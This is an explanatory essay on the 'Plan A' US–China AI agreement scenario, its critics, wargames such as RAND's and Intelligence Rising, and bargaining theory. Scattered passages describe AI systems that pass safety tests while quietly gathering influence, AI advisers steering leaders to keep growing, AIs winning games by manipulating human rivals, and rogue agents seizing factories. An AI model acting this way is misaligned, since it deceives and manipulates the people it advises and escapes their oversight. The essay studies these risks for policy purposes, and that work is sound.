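After long negotiations, training resumes under a policy called total research transparency, which requires AI companies to publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, along with a running log of what happens in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private. The trained models also stay secret, partly because a hidden project could use them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's estimate that, without restrictions, AI would go from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence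 in only two months.

Each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and can see what the other's companies are doing. If something alarms one government, it complains, bargains or threatens until the other side stops. Both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, and within a year or two most other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip industry have joined.

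The ceiling rises until the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts. The countries then pause again and set huge numbers of these systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo thinks the countries can keep AI of that level under control even if it isn't fully trustworthy. They go further only when the safety problem looks solved, around 2040.

Even with the slowdown in Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that he wanted superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a single year. Plan A allows far more AI development than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would stop it near its current level.

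#### Undoing progress if the deal fails

Under Plan A, the governments keep building data centres during the deal, so its collapse would be more dangerous every year. In Kokotajlo's example, if the two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029, their extra compute and research might have cut this to a month by 2033. Any pause has this problem, which Gan modelled, but Plan A makes it worse by deliberately expanding compute.

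One proposal is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. The other is to put the data centres where the rival could seize them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would presumably wreck its own chips rather than let the other capture them.

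*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Larsen accepts expanding compute is wise only if three conditions all hold: scaling up quickly must bring large benefits, such as staying ahead of secret projects; verification must be reliable; and the arrangement for destroying compute must work. These conditions are demanding, since nobody has tried verification or compute destruction on anything like this scale.

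### Would China and the United States want it?

The deal appeals to China mainly because it ends a race that China is losing. In the scenario's 2029, the United States has a clear lead in AI and compute that is set to grow. Alexander writes that an enforced tie would therefore favour China. The Chinese leaders also share some of the American worries about disruption and loss of control.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal unless they become frightened of the technology or conclude that they can't catch up before superintelligence arrives. Chinese commentary in 2026 gave little sign of that conclusion.

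Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably the harder country to persuade. Its officials are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but they are also ahead, which makes it easy to believe that continuing is safe. For people who doubt the danger of losing control, he offers two other reasons for a deal. Whoever controls superintelligence first could become a dictator, and a country that sees a rival about to gain that power might start a war to prevent it. These arguments could appeal to many voters, employees and foreign governments. They are weakest, as he concedes, with the president and the heads of the AI companies, whose consent the plan needs first. The scenario also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

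#### Friedman's objection about the bargain

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger does not give two rivals a bargain they can both accept. They still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sees whose research, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with links to the military. Plan A offers China American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks Washington would reject the deal because of these concessions, but that if the Americans withheld them to preserve a decisive advantage, the Chinese government would see the deal as containment.

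Kokotajlo has a partial answer. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated the American companies, so publishing the algorithms gives away less than it seems to. He also says the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout.

The first point holds for today's leaky companies, but Plan A also moves research into new data centres that even a foreign government could not easily break into. A deal that kept the new security but dropped the publication would protect American secrets much better than the present situation, and American negotiators would surely notice this. The second point fits awkwardly with Alexander's "enforced tie", because if both countries have equally capable AI, the one with more chips can run many more copies. Plan A can present the deal to Americans as a lasting lead and to the Chinese as a tie, and both descriptions are partly true, but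 each side will read what the other is told.

So far the evidence favours Friedman, given the chip rule of November 2026 and Bessent's insistence on an American lead. A later government could think differently. Nothing in the talks yet suggests that either side is seeking the exchange Plan A describes.

Friedman also disputes the idea that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the stakes. He argues that they could understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. This seems broadly right. Fear of falling behind could make the Party want a limit on the United States without making it willing to publish what happens in Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo himself thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan.

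#### Could either government carry it out?

Friedman's other main criticism concerns state capacity, a government's practical ability to do a particular job. In his view, Plan A gives both countries the strengths of both systems. In the plan, the United States can suddenly direct its companies as the Chinese government can, although private firms own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and the courts hear property claims. China suddenly accepts independent auditing and truthful disclosure, which its political system is poorly suited to provide.

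Kokotajlo replies that governments can change direction abruptly in a crisis. He points out that the Trump administration went from rejecting AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. He also cites the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies. He imagines Plan A as being like that alliance, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a treaty that the leaders sign before going home.

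These examples show that leaders can reverse a policy quickly. They are much weaker evidence of whether agencies could run an inspection system for a decade. A president can stop a product with one order, but officials need years of money, staff and legal authority to monitor every large data centre in two countries. The wartime alliance also ended within a few years of victory, when the common enemy was gone. An arrangement less formal than a treaty would avoid a Senate vote but depend more on each new president. A deal struck in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036.

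Other countries are a further difficulty. Alexander says their participation is not strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China can really do much with AI. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, among others, would bargain for security guarantees, access and money. Taiwan at least would have considerable leverage, since inspectors can only follow new chips if they can enter the factories. Kokotajlo is flexible about the host countries, and says the negotiators can pay another country if Canada refuses.

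### Would the limits hold?

#### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The authors expect a secret project to lose. In their example, the Chinese government builds one beneath a hydroelectric power station, and they estimated its electricity, supply of smuggled chips and research speed. Alexander reports that with 1.5% of its compute, China would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

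Some people think a small secret project could succeed much faster than Kokotajlo estimates. He replies that if a cluster with a tiny fraction of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies' data centres could do it in months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than the deal. This is a good reason to prefer an imperfect deal to none, but the deal would still fail if he has underestimated the secret project.

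Smuggling could also stop a deal that both governments want. If Chinese companies have smuggled in chips that their own government can't locate, China can't give a complete account of its supply even if it is honest, and the Americans would suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants the US to enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, and he thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far. By his logic, the rule of November 2026 could help or harm verification, depending on whether it stops shipments or leads to more smuggling.

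Algorithms are harder to limit than chips. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that researchers might publish a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another, with each country posting officials in the other's laboratories. Another participant replied that if such a method appeared, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. One of the scenario's authors added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if there were enough political support.

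In the scenario, the countries try to get most of their progress from larger training runs and to slow algorithmic progress. It is unclear how well this would work when every advance is public. Publication lets each government see what the other's researchers have found, but anyone running a secret project can use the same discoveries.

#### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Tom Davidson's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, concerns the compute that builds up during the deal. If the deal collapsed, the new chips would speed up any race that followed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* recommends the critique for its doubts about whether mutually assured compute destruction is feasible.

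Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, also pointed out that if the US destroyed China's new data centres, China could do the same to American ones. An American president would therefore have to accept a severe economic loss to punish a violation, and that loss would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. Kokotajlo replied that the loss is a deliberate part of the design. He doesn't want governments to threaten each other's compute over tariffs, and he means the option to be used against a rival that is about to gain overwhelming power.

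One threat probably cannot serve both purposes. By the mid-2030s, switching off most of the compute would be a national disaster in a country where 92% of people do not work and live partly on a dividend from AI. A violator might reasonably bet that the other side would hesitate to do it, particularly if the violation was ambiguous or came in small steps.

Friedman, by contrast, fears that placing data centres where a rival can seize them would give each side a reason to strike or sabotage first in a crisis, because whoever waits may lose everything. Even a false alarm could trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because submarines and other forces survive a first strike, whereas these data centres are deliberately vulnerable. Chips that need a code from the rival would avoid the rush to attack, but only if both governments trusted that nobody had hacked them or built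 in a back door.

### The odds its authors give

Friedman reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. The 80,000 Hours show notes give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording may explain the higher numbers, so they aren't good evidence that the team became more optimistic during July.

According to Friedman, Plan A also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same each year, it would be a little over 6% annually, and the agreement would have a slightly below even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, as Plan A requires, without collapse or serious damage. The chance that the deal both happens and lasts that long is then between 1.5% and 7% using the range Friedman reports, and between 2.5% and 10% using the other.

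The risk is treated as constant only to simplify the arithmetic. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe, and he expects that risk to be highest in the early years, while they are still inexperienced. The risk that the deal breaks down, which he ranks second, might instead peak during a crisis over Taiwan or after an election. The timing of a collapse also matters, because an agreement that lasted six years would already have provided much of the time it was meant to secure.

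Even if the governments carry out Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. This is hard to reconcile with the 48%. He believes that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under race conditions, and that a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal. If 48% of deals broke down and half of those ended in loss of control, catastrophe would follow in about 24% of cases, not counting deals that held but failed because regulators made a fatal error. Both numbers can be right if many of the "seriously impaired" deals recover, or if destroying the new compute and the extra years of safety research make a later race much less deadly. They may also come from different people using different definitions. Either way, the 15% seems to depend heavily on the part of the plan that Davidson and Friedman doubt.

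Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, puts his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, when full automation is still about a year away. If his median is right, the presidents would be opening negotiations after the event the talks were supposed to prevent.

### Starting at home

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. Richard Ngo's *Selective optimism*, a critique of the scenario, argues that domestic concerns might drive AI policy in each country more than the race between them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he sympathised. He now thinks his team too readily accepted the Washington view that the US can't regulate AI until China does, when large parts of the American public already want regulation whatever other countries do.

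He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One early step might be to require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each today. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%, and officials could check compliance without much technical skill. China would gain a little ground, but he thinks much of its progress depends on copying American ideas, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

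This version is more politically plausible because it doesn't require two rival governments to take a large risk at the same moment. A country that has already restrained its own industry is also more credible when it asks another to do the same. But the US would give up some of its bargaining power before the talks began. If China benefited from US restraint but refused to match it, American supporters of regulation would be in a difficult position.

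Friedman would also start smaller, but would include the rival government. He suggests notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities and conditional relief from export controls, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. The incident channel fits the beginning of his path much better than the beginning of Plan A. However, if Kokotajlo is roughly right about automation, a gradual approach may reach its first serious limit too late.

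### Stories without a deal

The AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios in which the president chooses differently. In Plan D, for "default", American companies race as fast as they can and the government puts AI in charge of more and more military and industrial work. In Plan C, the government adds safeguards, but only as many as it can without losing its lead, which limits the delay to a few months. Plan B combines this caution with attempts to hold China back, possibly by sabotage.

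In these stories, the governments negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. Public debate in the US usually treats Chinese secrecy as the obstacle to inspection. A verified limit would also put Chinese inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the most valuable data centres in the United States, which no American official has publicly offered.

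In Plan S, short for "shut it all down", the two countries make a deal and stop development. The authors prefer this plan if a deal would be stable and if building more capable AI early on would add little to safety, but they think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Going by the figures Friedman reports, Plan A isn't obviously much more stable.

Other scenarios vary the technology rather than the diplomacy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes "A bright winter", in which AI runs out of good training data and reaches a hard ceiling despite ever more compute. Agents still struggle with complicated tasks in 2029. Leaders would then have little reason or need to accept foreign inspectors. In another of its scenarios, "Decentralised mayhem", open AI systems spiral out of control, with cyberattacks and a public backlash.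 There would be plenty of alarm, but a US–China agreement to monitor large data centres would do little about models that people can already download.

A deal like Plan A therefore requires AI to advance fast enough to frighten both countries' leaders, but slowly enough to give them time to negotiate, and to still depend on large data centres. The table shows what the AI Futures Project assumed in each of its scenarios.

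| Assumption | Race ending (2025) | Slowdown ending (2025) | Plan A (2026) | Plans B, C and D (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear of war between countries that have superintelligence | Fear of war, with the American AI under control and the Chinese one not | Repeated AI shocks and a US election dominated by AI | The same alarm as in Plan A |
| Date of deal | 2029 | July 2028 | 2029 | None |
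| Parties | US and China formally, their AIs in practice | US and China, with AIs doing much of the bargaining | US and China, then most countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | US and China negotiate and fail |
| Terms | A jointly designed AI replaces both countries' systems and enforces peace | End of the arms race; only authorised AI may run | Declared chips, a pause of about six months, published research, a shared ceiling on capabilities | No shared limit |
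| Verification | Left to the AIs | Tamper-evident chips | Inspectors first, then monitored data centres | US refuses to let China verify its compliance |
| Durability | About a year, until the AI takeover of 2030 | Lasts, because AI enforces it | Needed until about 2040; reported 48% risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years | Not applicable |

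## Exercises with human players

In a tabletop exercise, the person playing China can reject an offer that looked sensible in a written scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on roughly 25 such exercises while developing *AI 2027*.

Several groups have run many AI exercises, but their published accounts mostly describe what players argued about and rarely report how many games ended in a deal. The accounts are therefore poor evidence of how likely an agreement is. They are more useful for seeing what pushes players towards or away from a deal.

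### How a game runs

In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, typically four teams play as governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create the game, said his team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version but that it "just doesn't work", although players can get through an abbreviated one in about three hours.

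The AI Futures Project's exercise adds players for Europe, the AI safety community and the AI systems. The AI player draws goals that may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. The other players have to judge which kind it has from its behaviour and any safety tests they run.

RAND, a US research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which all the players are on the same side. Usually, ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. RAND notes that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. The meeting lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

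In each turn of these games, the players hear what has happened, discuss it and decide how to respond. RAND writes both turns of its scenarios in advance, and the facilitator leads the discussion. In Intelligence Rising, the moderator also decides the consequences of the players' actions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The ruling is defensible, but another moderator might have had China restrict rare earth exports instead, as the Chinese government did in 2025, and the players would then have faced a trade dispute rather than the threat of war.

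Most of the learning is supposed to happen in the debrief. At the end of a RAND exercise, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first decisions in light of what they found out later. Some groups also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to identify what someone could have done to prevent it.

### A turn in which the US might offer a pause

The following turn is invented, but it borrows the set-up of an AI Futures Project game that started about nine months before superintelligence.

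The leading American company tells the president that its newest model has passed every safety test. The player for the safety community replies that the tests check for obvious misbehaviour and would miss a model that behaves well while it gathers influence. The president must decide whether to offer China a six-month halt in training.

Each player knows something the others do not. The president has seen the test results but does not know whether China has hidden chips. The Chinese leader knows about the chips but has heard only rumours about the tests. The AI player knows the AI's goals, and both leaders are asking AI systems for advice.

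The president proposes that both countries halt and accept inspections. The Chinese leader, whose country is behind, likes the idea but wants inspectors in American data centres before any Chinese machine goes idle. The company objects that the inspectors would learn its methods. The president asks an AI adviser to draft a compromise, and it suggests lighter inspections. This may be good advice, or the AI may be trying to keep growing. The president accepts, and both leaders sign.

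The Chinese leader then passes the facilitator a note saying that one hidden cluster will keep running. Nobody has tried to police a halt like this, so the facilitator has to guess how likely the inspectors are to find it. If the facilitator gives them an 80% chance each turn, they will almost certainly find the cluster within three turns, and China would be foolish to cheat. At 20%, the cluster has a slightly better than even chance of staying hidden for three turns. The facilitator's guess therefore largely determines whether the deal works, even though the players did all the bargaining.

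### What happened to diplomacy

#### Intelligence Rising

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have reported on 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The facilitators' report is a structured reflection on what they saw, and does not give the rate at which teams made or kept deals.

Even so, facilitators kept seeing agreements over 43 games, which weakens the objection that rivalry always prevents players from agreeing. However, the people who drew the lessons also ran the games. A facilitator's belief that races are dangerous and agreements fragile can affect both their rulings during play and what they choose to record afterwards.

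#### Two AI Futures games with opposite results

There is no public tally for the AI Futures Project's exercises either. One player has described two of them, which went in opposite directions.

The first resembled Plan A. The president, who was unusually competent and very worried about AI, led an international agreement to pause it for as long as possible. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise the United States would probably win the race. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

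In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the competent and worried one. It found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected in real life. China put its resources into closing the compute gap and sought support for a treaty. It had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about losing control of AI, and it could not win over even an economic partner like Brazil, which was afraid to oppose the United States. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

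These are single games, and more than one thing changed between them, so they can't be used to estimate probabilities. But the explanation is convincing: the weaker side has little to bargain with unless the leading side is frightened too. The real talks of late 2026 are closer to the second game in this respect, because Trump opposes controlling AI. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively in that game and sought a deal earlier. China had little time to do so, because only nine months remained.

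A weakness of the cautious-America game is that China accepted because it knew it was losing. Everyone in a game works from the designers' assumptions about how much compute each side has and how soon superintelligence will arrive. Real Chinese leaders make their own estimates and may still think they can catch up. The game therefore leaves out what American negotiators would find hardest, which is proving to China that it is losing.

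At one point in the "Optimal China" game, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. Taiwan immediately became much more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining compute. If a government carried out Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, countries would compete for control of the chip factories, so any plan to destroy compute also needs to cover Taiwan.

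The AIs also won largely through persuasion. Once AI passed a certain level of capability, every important player needed AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. American safety tests had not caught the problem because they mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. The player who described the game was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive. If the game had assumed less persuasive AI, human negotiators would have had a much better chance.

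#### RAND's exercises

RAND has run the largest series of exercises with human players. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported hundreds of simulations, with international partners among the players.

The format RAND has described in most detail has no Chinese team, so players can recommend a deal but nobody can accept or break one. These exercises are therefore useless for estimating how often talks succeed, but they are much better evidence of when American officials and experts would want to start talks.

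*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which six groups played a scenario where China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the next turn, an American company says it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks the government for help. The players disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an entente, or friendly understanding, with China. The published summary does not include the number of players on each side.

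The disagreement seems to come from what players already believed about AI, since people in the same session heard the same briefing. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though it would bypass the government's normal procedures. This suggests that a warning shot might not unite a government behind an agreement. If the event also showed how powerful AI had become, it could strengthen those who wanted to race.

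The other scenario clearly relevant to diplomacy begins with a cyberattack that hijacks vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attacks to AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs from 2025.

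How players wanted to deal with China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. They did not think the government could prepare for a fight over Taiwan and seek close cooperation at the same time.

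Cooperation therefore depended on identifying the culprit quickly. RAND ran this scenario more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It allowed a week for finding the culprit, about as long as OpenAI needed after that attack ended. In a deadlier attack, a week would be plenty of time to send ships towards Taiwan. The incident channel could help, but a Chinese denial alone would not settle much, because China would also deny an attack it had carried out. American officials would need technical evidence, such as logs, that they could check for themselves.

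The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these needs China's consent. A 2026 RAND exercise about AI and biology produced similar proposals. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better monitoring of proliferation, earlier warning of outbreaks and more intelligence work among the capabilities proposed for the US government. Most of the proposals are things the United States can do alone, which is not surprising because RAND asks how the United States should prepare.

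#### Other games

Other institutes have mostly simulated crises rather than negotiations over limits. In July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees played through a Taiwan crisis at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that they had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. This may have prepared them better for an AI-enabled attack, but it gave them no practice in judging an agreement.

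The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. RAND's players faced much the same puzzle, which is useful because either an accident or sabotage could leave those signs. Georgia Tech ran a half-day pilot in which faculty members represented governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, during biological and cyber threats.

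The US government has run at least one game of its own. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, organised a simulation in the White House Situation Room of how an AI arms race with China might turn out, including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the simulation influenced the tight controls on advanced chip sales to China that Sullivan backed, or whether any participant tried to negotiate.

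The table covers the exercises for which there is some public record of diplomacy.

| Exercise | Games | Who played China | Outcome for diplomacy | Did a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually a separate team | Agreements recurred; no count | Robustness a recurring problem; no count |
| AI Futures, cautious United States | 1 | A separate player or team | US led a pause and China accepted | Yes, long enough for the humans to win |
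| AI Futures, "Optimal China" | 1 | A separate player or team | China sought a pause and failed | No deal |
| RAND, Chinese AGI programme | 6 | Not part of the described format | Some players wanted an entente; no count | Not tested |
| RAND, rogue AI agents | 4 | Nobody | Players wanted fast cooperation if a rogue AI was to blame | Not tested |

### How far to trust the results

The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has hosted games meant to produce knowledge as well as training. CGSR (2026) argues that games can build up knowledge about whether a course of action is viable if their designers follow the scientific method, but that only a few wargames have met this standard so far. Following the scientific method in games about US–China agreements would mean playing the same game many times, changing one thing at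 a time and deciding in advance what counts as a deal.

Small samples are the most obvious problem. If RAND's four groups had played against a Chinese team and the true rate of agreement were only 47%, all four would still have reached a deal about one time in twenty. Even with 43 games, a result of around half would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. These figures also assume that the games were independent and identical, which they were not. RAND's team made small changes to its rogue AI scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion.

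#### Who is in the room

Some players in these exercises would not be the ones making decisions in a real crisis. RAND's four runs on rogue AI had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one group, all the players were officials, including three who had held the most senior posts. In another, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues sought this variety because nobody knows which kind of expertise an AI crisis will demand. The variety is good for collecting ideas, but it makes the groups a weak guide to what a real cabinet would do.

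The Chinese side is harder to play realistically. In a wargame that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in Washington in autumn 2025, a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played the Chinese generals. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a journalist who took part, describes how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis over Taiwan escalate out of control. Such players may know Chinese strategy well, but they have learned much of it from the same American debate as their opponents, so they are unlikely to surprise those opponents in the way a Chinese official would.

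This could bias the results in either direction. An American who thinks of China as relentlessly ambitious may refuse offers that Chinese leaders would accept. But players may also accept inspections that Chinese leaders would refuse, because a player risks nothing by letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, while a real official might fear for his career and the Communist Party might fear for its control. A game with Western players can therefore hardly test Friedman's argument that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still reject inspection. RAND mentions international partners but does not say whether any of them were Chinese.

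Players also skip most of the work of making an agreement. A team can trade away the American lead without persuading the Senate or facing a lawsuit from a company, which probably makes deals too easy to reach. But short sessions also make deals harder to reach, because strangers with two hours, or even five, have little time to build trust or explore a compromise, while real diplomats can meet for years.

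#### What the designers say

RAND answers doubts about realism by saying that the aim of its games is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". Girven wants players to discover which decisions, capabilities and plans a government would need. Smith and colleagues add that games are useful when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem fit together. They expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, so practising for crises makes sense even if no particular scenario comes true. They plan to judge which policies work best only after running a single scenario enough times.

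This is a good defence of the exercises, but also a reason not to use them for forecasting. The finding that players wanted opposite things from China depending on who was to blame is useful even from a small sample, because readers can follow the reasoning and judge whether it would apply to real officials. The percentage of games that ended in a deal would be less useful, because its meaning would depend on the players and the rulebook.

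One reader criticized the AI Futures Project's game for having only a handful of AI factions. The reader thought that future AIs would have thousands or millions of separate goals, set mainly by the instructions each copy receives. Someone involved in the game replied that it did include many factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. In one phase, a single AI far ahead of the rest had nearly half the compute. The reply is reasonable if compute stays that concentrated, but it also shows how much the designers have to assume before play begins. They encouraged the critic to build a different version.

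Varying the exercise would be more informative than repeating the same version. A designer could offer several groups the same pause, tell half of them that inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a hidden cluster and the other half 20%, and record who signs and who cheats. If the Chinese players signed at both levels, weak verification would seem less of an obstacle to reaching a deal, though it might still cause the deal to collapse. If they signed only at 80%, negotiators would have good reason to work on inspection first. Replacing the Western players with Chinese specialists under the same rules would then show how much the result depended on who was playing.

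## Theories of why rivals accept or refuse limits

Political scientists have long modelled why rivals sign, refuse or cheat on limits, mostly to explain wars and arms races. They start by asking why states rarely agree to limits, even though racing is expensive and there should be some agreement that gives each rival what it expects to get from the race and saves both the cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output, with few agreed limits.

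The explanations below include small numerical examples. The payoffs and probabilities are all invented, and the examples show only how the arguments work.

### Dividing the gains

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a simple model of two states disputing territory, and the model adapts easily to AI. Suppose that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total, that the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race, and that racing destroys 20 of the 100 through accidents, waste and hostility. If they race, the United States expects 70% of the remaining 80, which is 56, and China expects 24. Any deal that gives the United States between 56 and 76, and China the rest, leaves both better off than racing.

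Now suppose Chinese leaders put their own chance of winning at 50%. They will want at least 40, so the Americans can get at most 60 and the room for a deal shrinks from 20 to 4. At 60% they will want at least 48. The two sides' minimum demands then add up to 104, and no division can satisfy both. Chris McGuire doubts the prospects for a limit partly because of this kind of Chinese optimism.

Evidence could correct such optimism, but Powell notes that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. An American company could prove its lead by showing Chinese officials its best unreleased model, but this would also show them what to copy.

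Even rivals who agree about the odds have to choose among many possible deals. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which both sides prefer any of several workable agreements to none but rank them differently. A cap that froze each country's present share of compute would keep the United States ahead, while an equal cap would give China the "enforced tie" of Plan A. Either cap might be better than an unlimited race, but each government could still hold out for the one it prefers. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

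Rivals can find it harder to agree on limits when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Earlier theorists thought that this expectation makes states cooperate more readily, because a state that cheats loses all the later benefits. Fearon agrees that it helps to enforce a deal once one exists, but argues that the terms of a lasting deal also matter more, so each side has more reason to delay in the hope of better ones. By this logic, a renewable one-year limit would be easier to negotiate than a limit meant to last until 2040, but also easier to abandon.

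A government that wants an advantage over its rival may still agree to limits. Maurer (2018) found in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that policymakers have often sought disarmament, stability and advantage at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government that believes in superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible, so the wish for a lead cannot by itself explain why deals fail. In principle, the United States could accept a limit that preserved its lead. China would presumably want compensation, such as access to chips, but the American rule of November 2026 moved in the opposite direction.

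### Promises that a stronger rival could break

Even if the two governments agree on a fair division today, one that is about to become much stronger may want to reopen the bargain later, and no court can stop it. Powell argues that the other side will foresee this and use its power while it still has some. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when both governments know everything about each other.

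For example, suppose AI brings benefits of 100 every year and the two countries are equally strong. A conflict would destroy a fifth of the benefits, so China could expect 40 a year if it fought now. But the United States will soon be strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning. From then on it can insist on 72 a year, which leaves China at most 28.

The Americans can offer at most the full 100 this year. Over six years, China would then receive 100 in the first year and 28 in each of the next five, or 240 in total, the same as it could expect from fighting now. Over seven years or more, China could expect more from fighting. The Americans would promise more than 28 in later years to avoid a fight, but China has no reason to believe them.

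If the American chance of winning rose only to 70%, the United States could insist on just 56, and China would keep up to 44. China would get less by fighting, so the deal would hold. This is why Powell stresses large and rapid shifts in power. The example also illustrates the political scientist Tingley's argument that valuing the future more can make conflict more likely when bargaining strength is changing.

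A country that expects to fall behind in AI has options short of invasion, such as sabotaging its rival's data centres. The leader can also have an incentive to act early if it expects to lose its lead, and American controls on chip exports look partly like an attempt to do so.

Unlike an ordinary promise, a verified limit slows the shift in power that would make the promise worthless. Coe and Vaynman find that a workable arms deal lets both sides escape the commitment problem. Plan A would lose part of this benefit because it lets compute accumulate.

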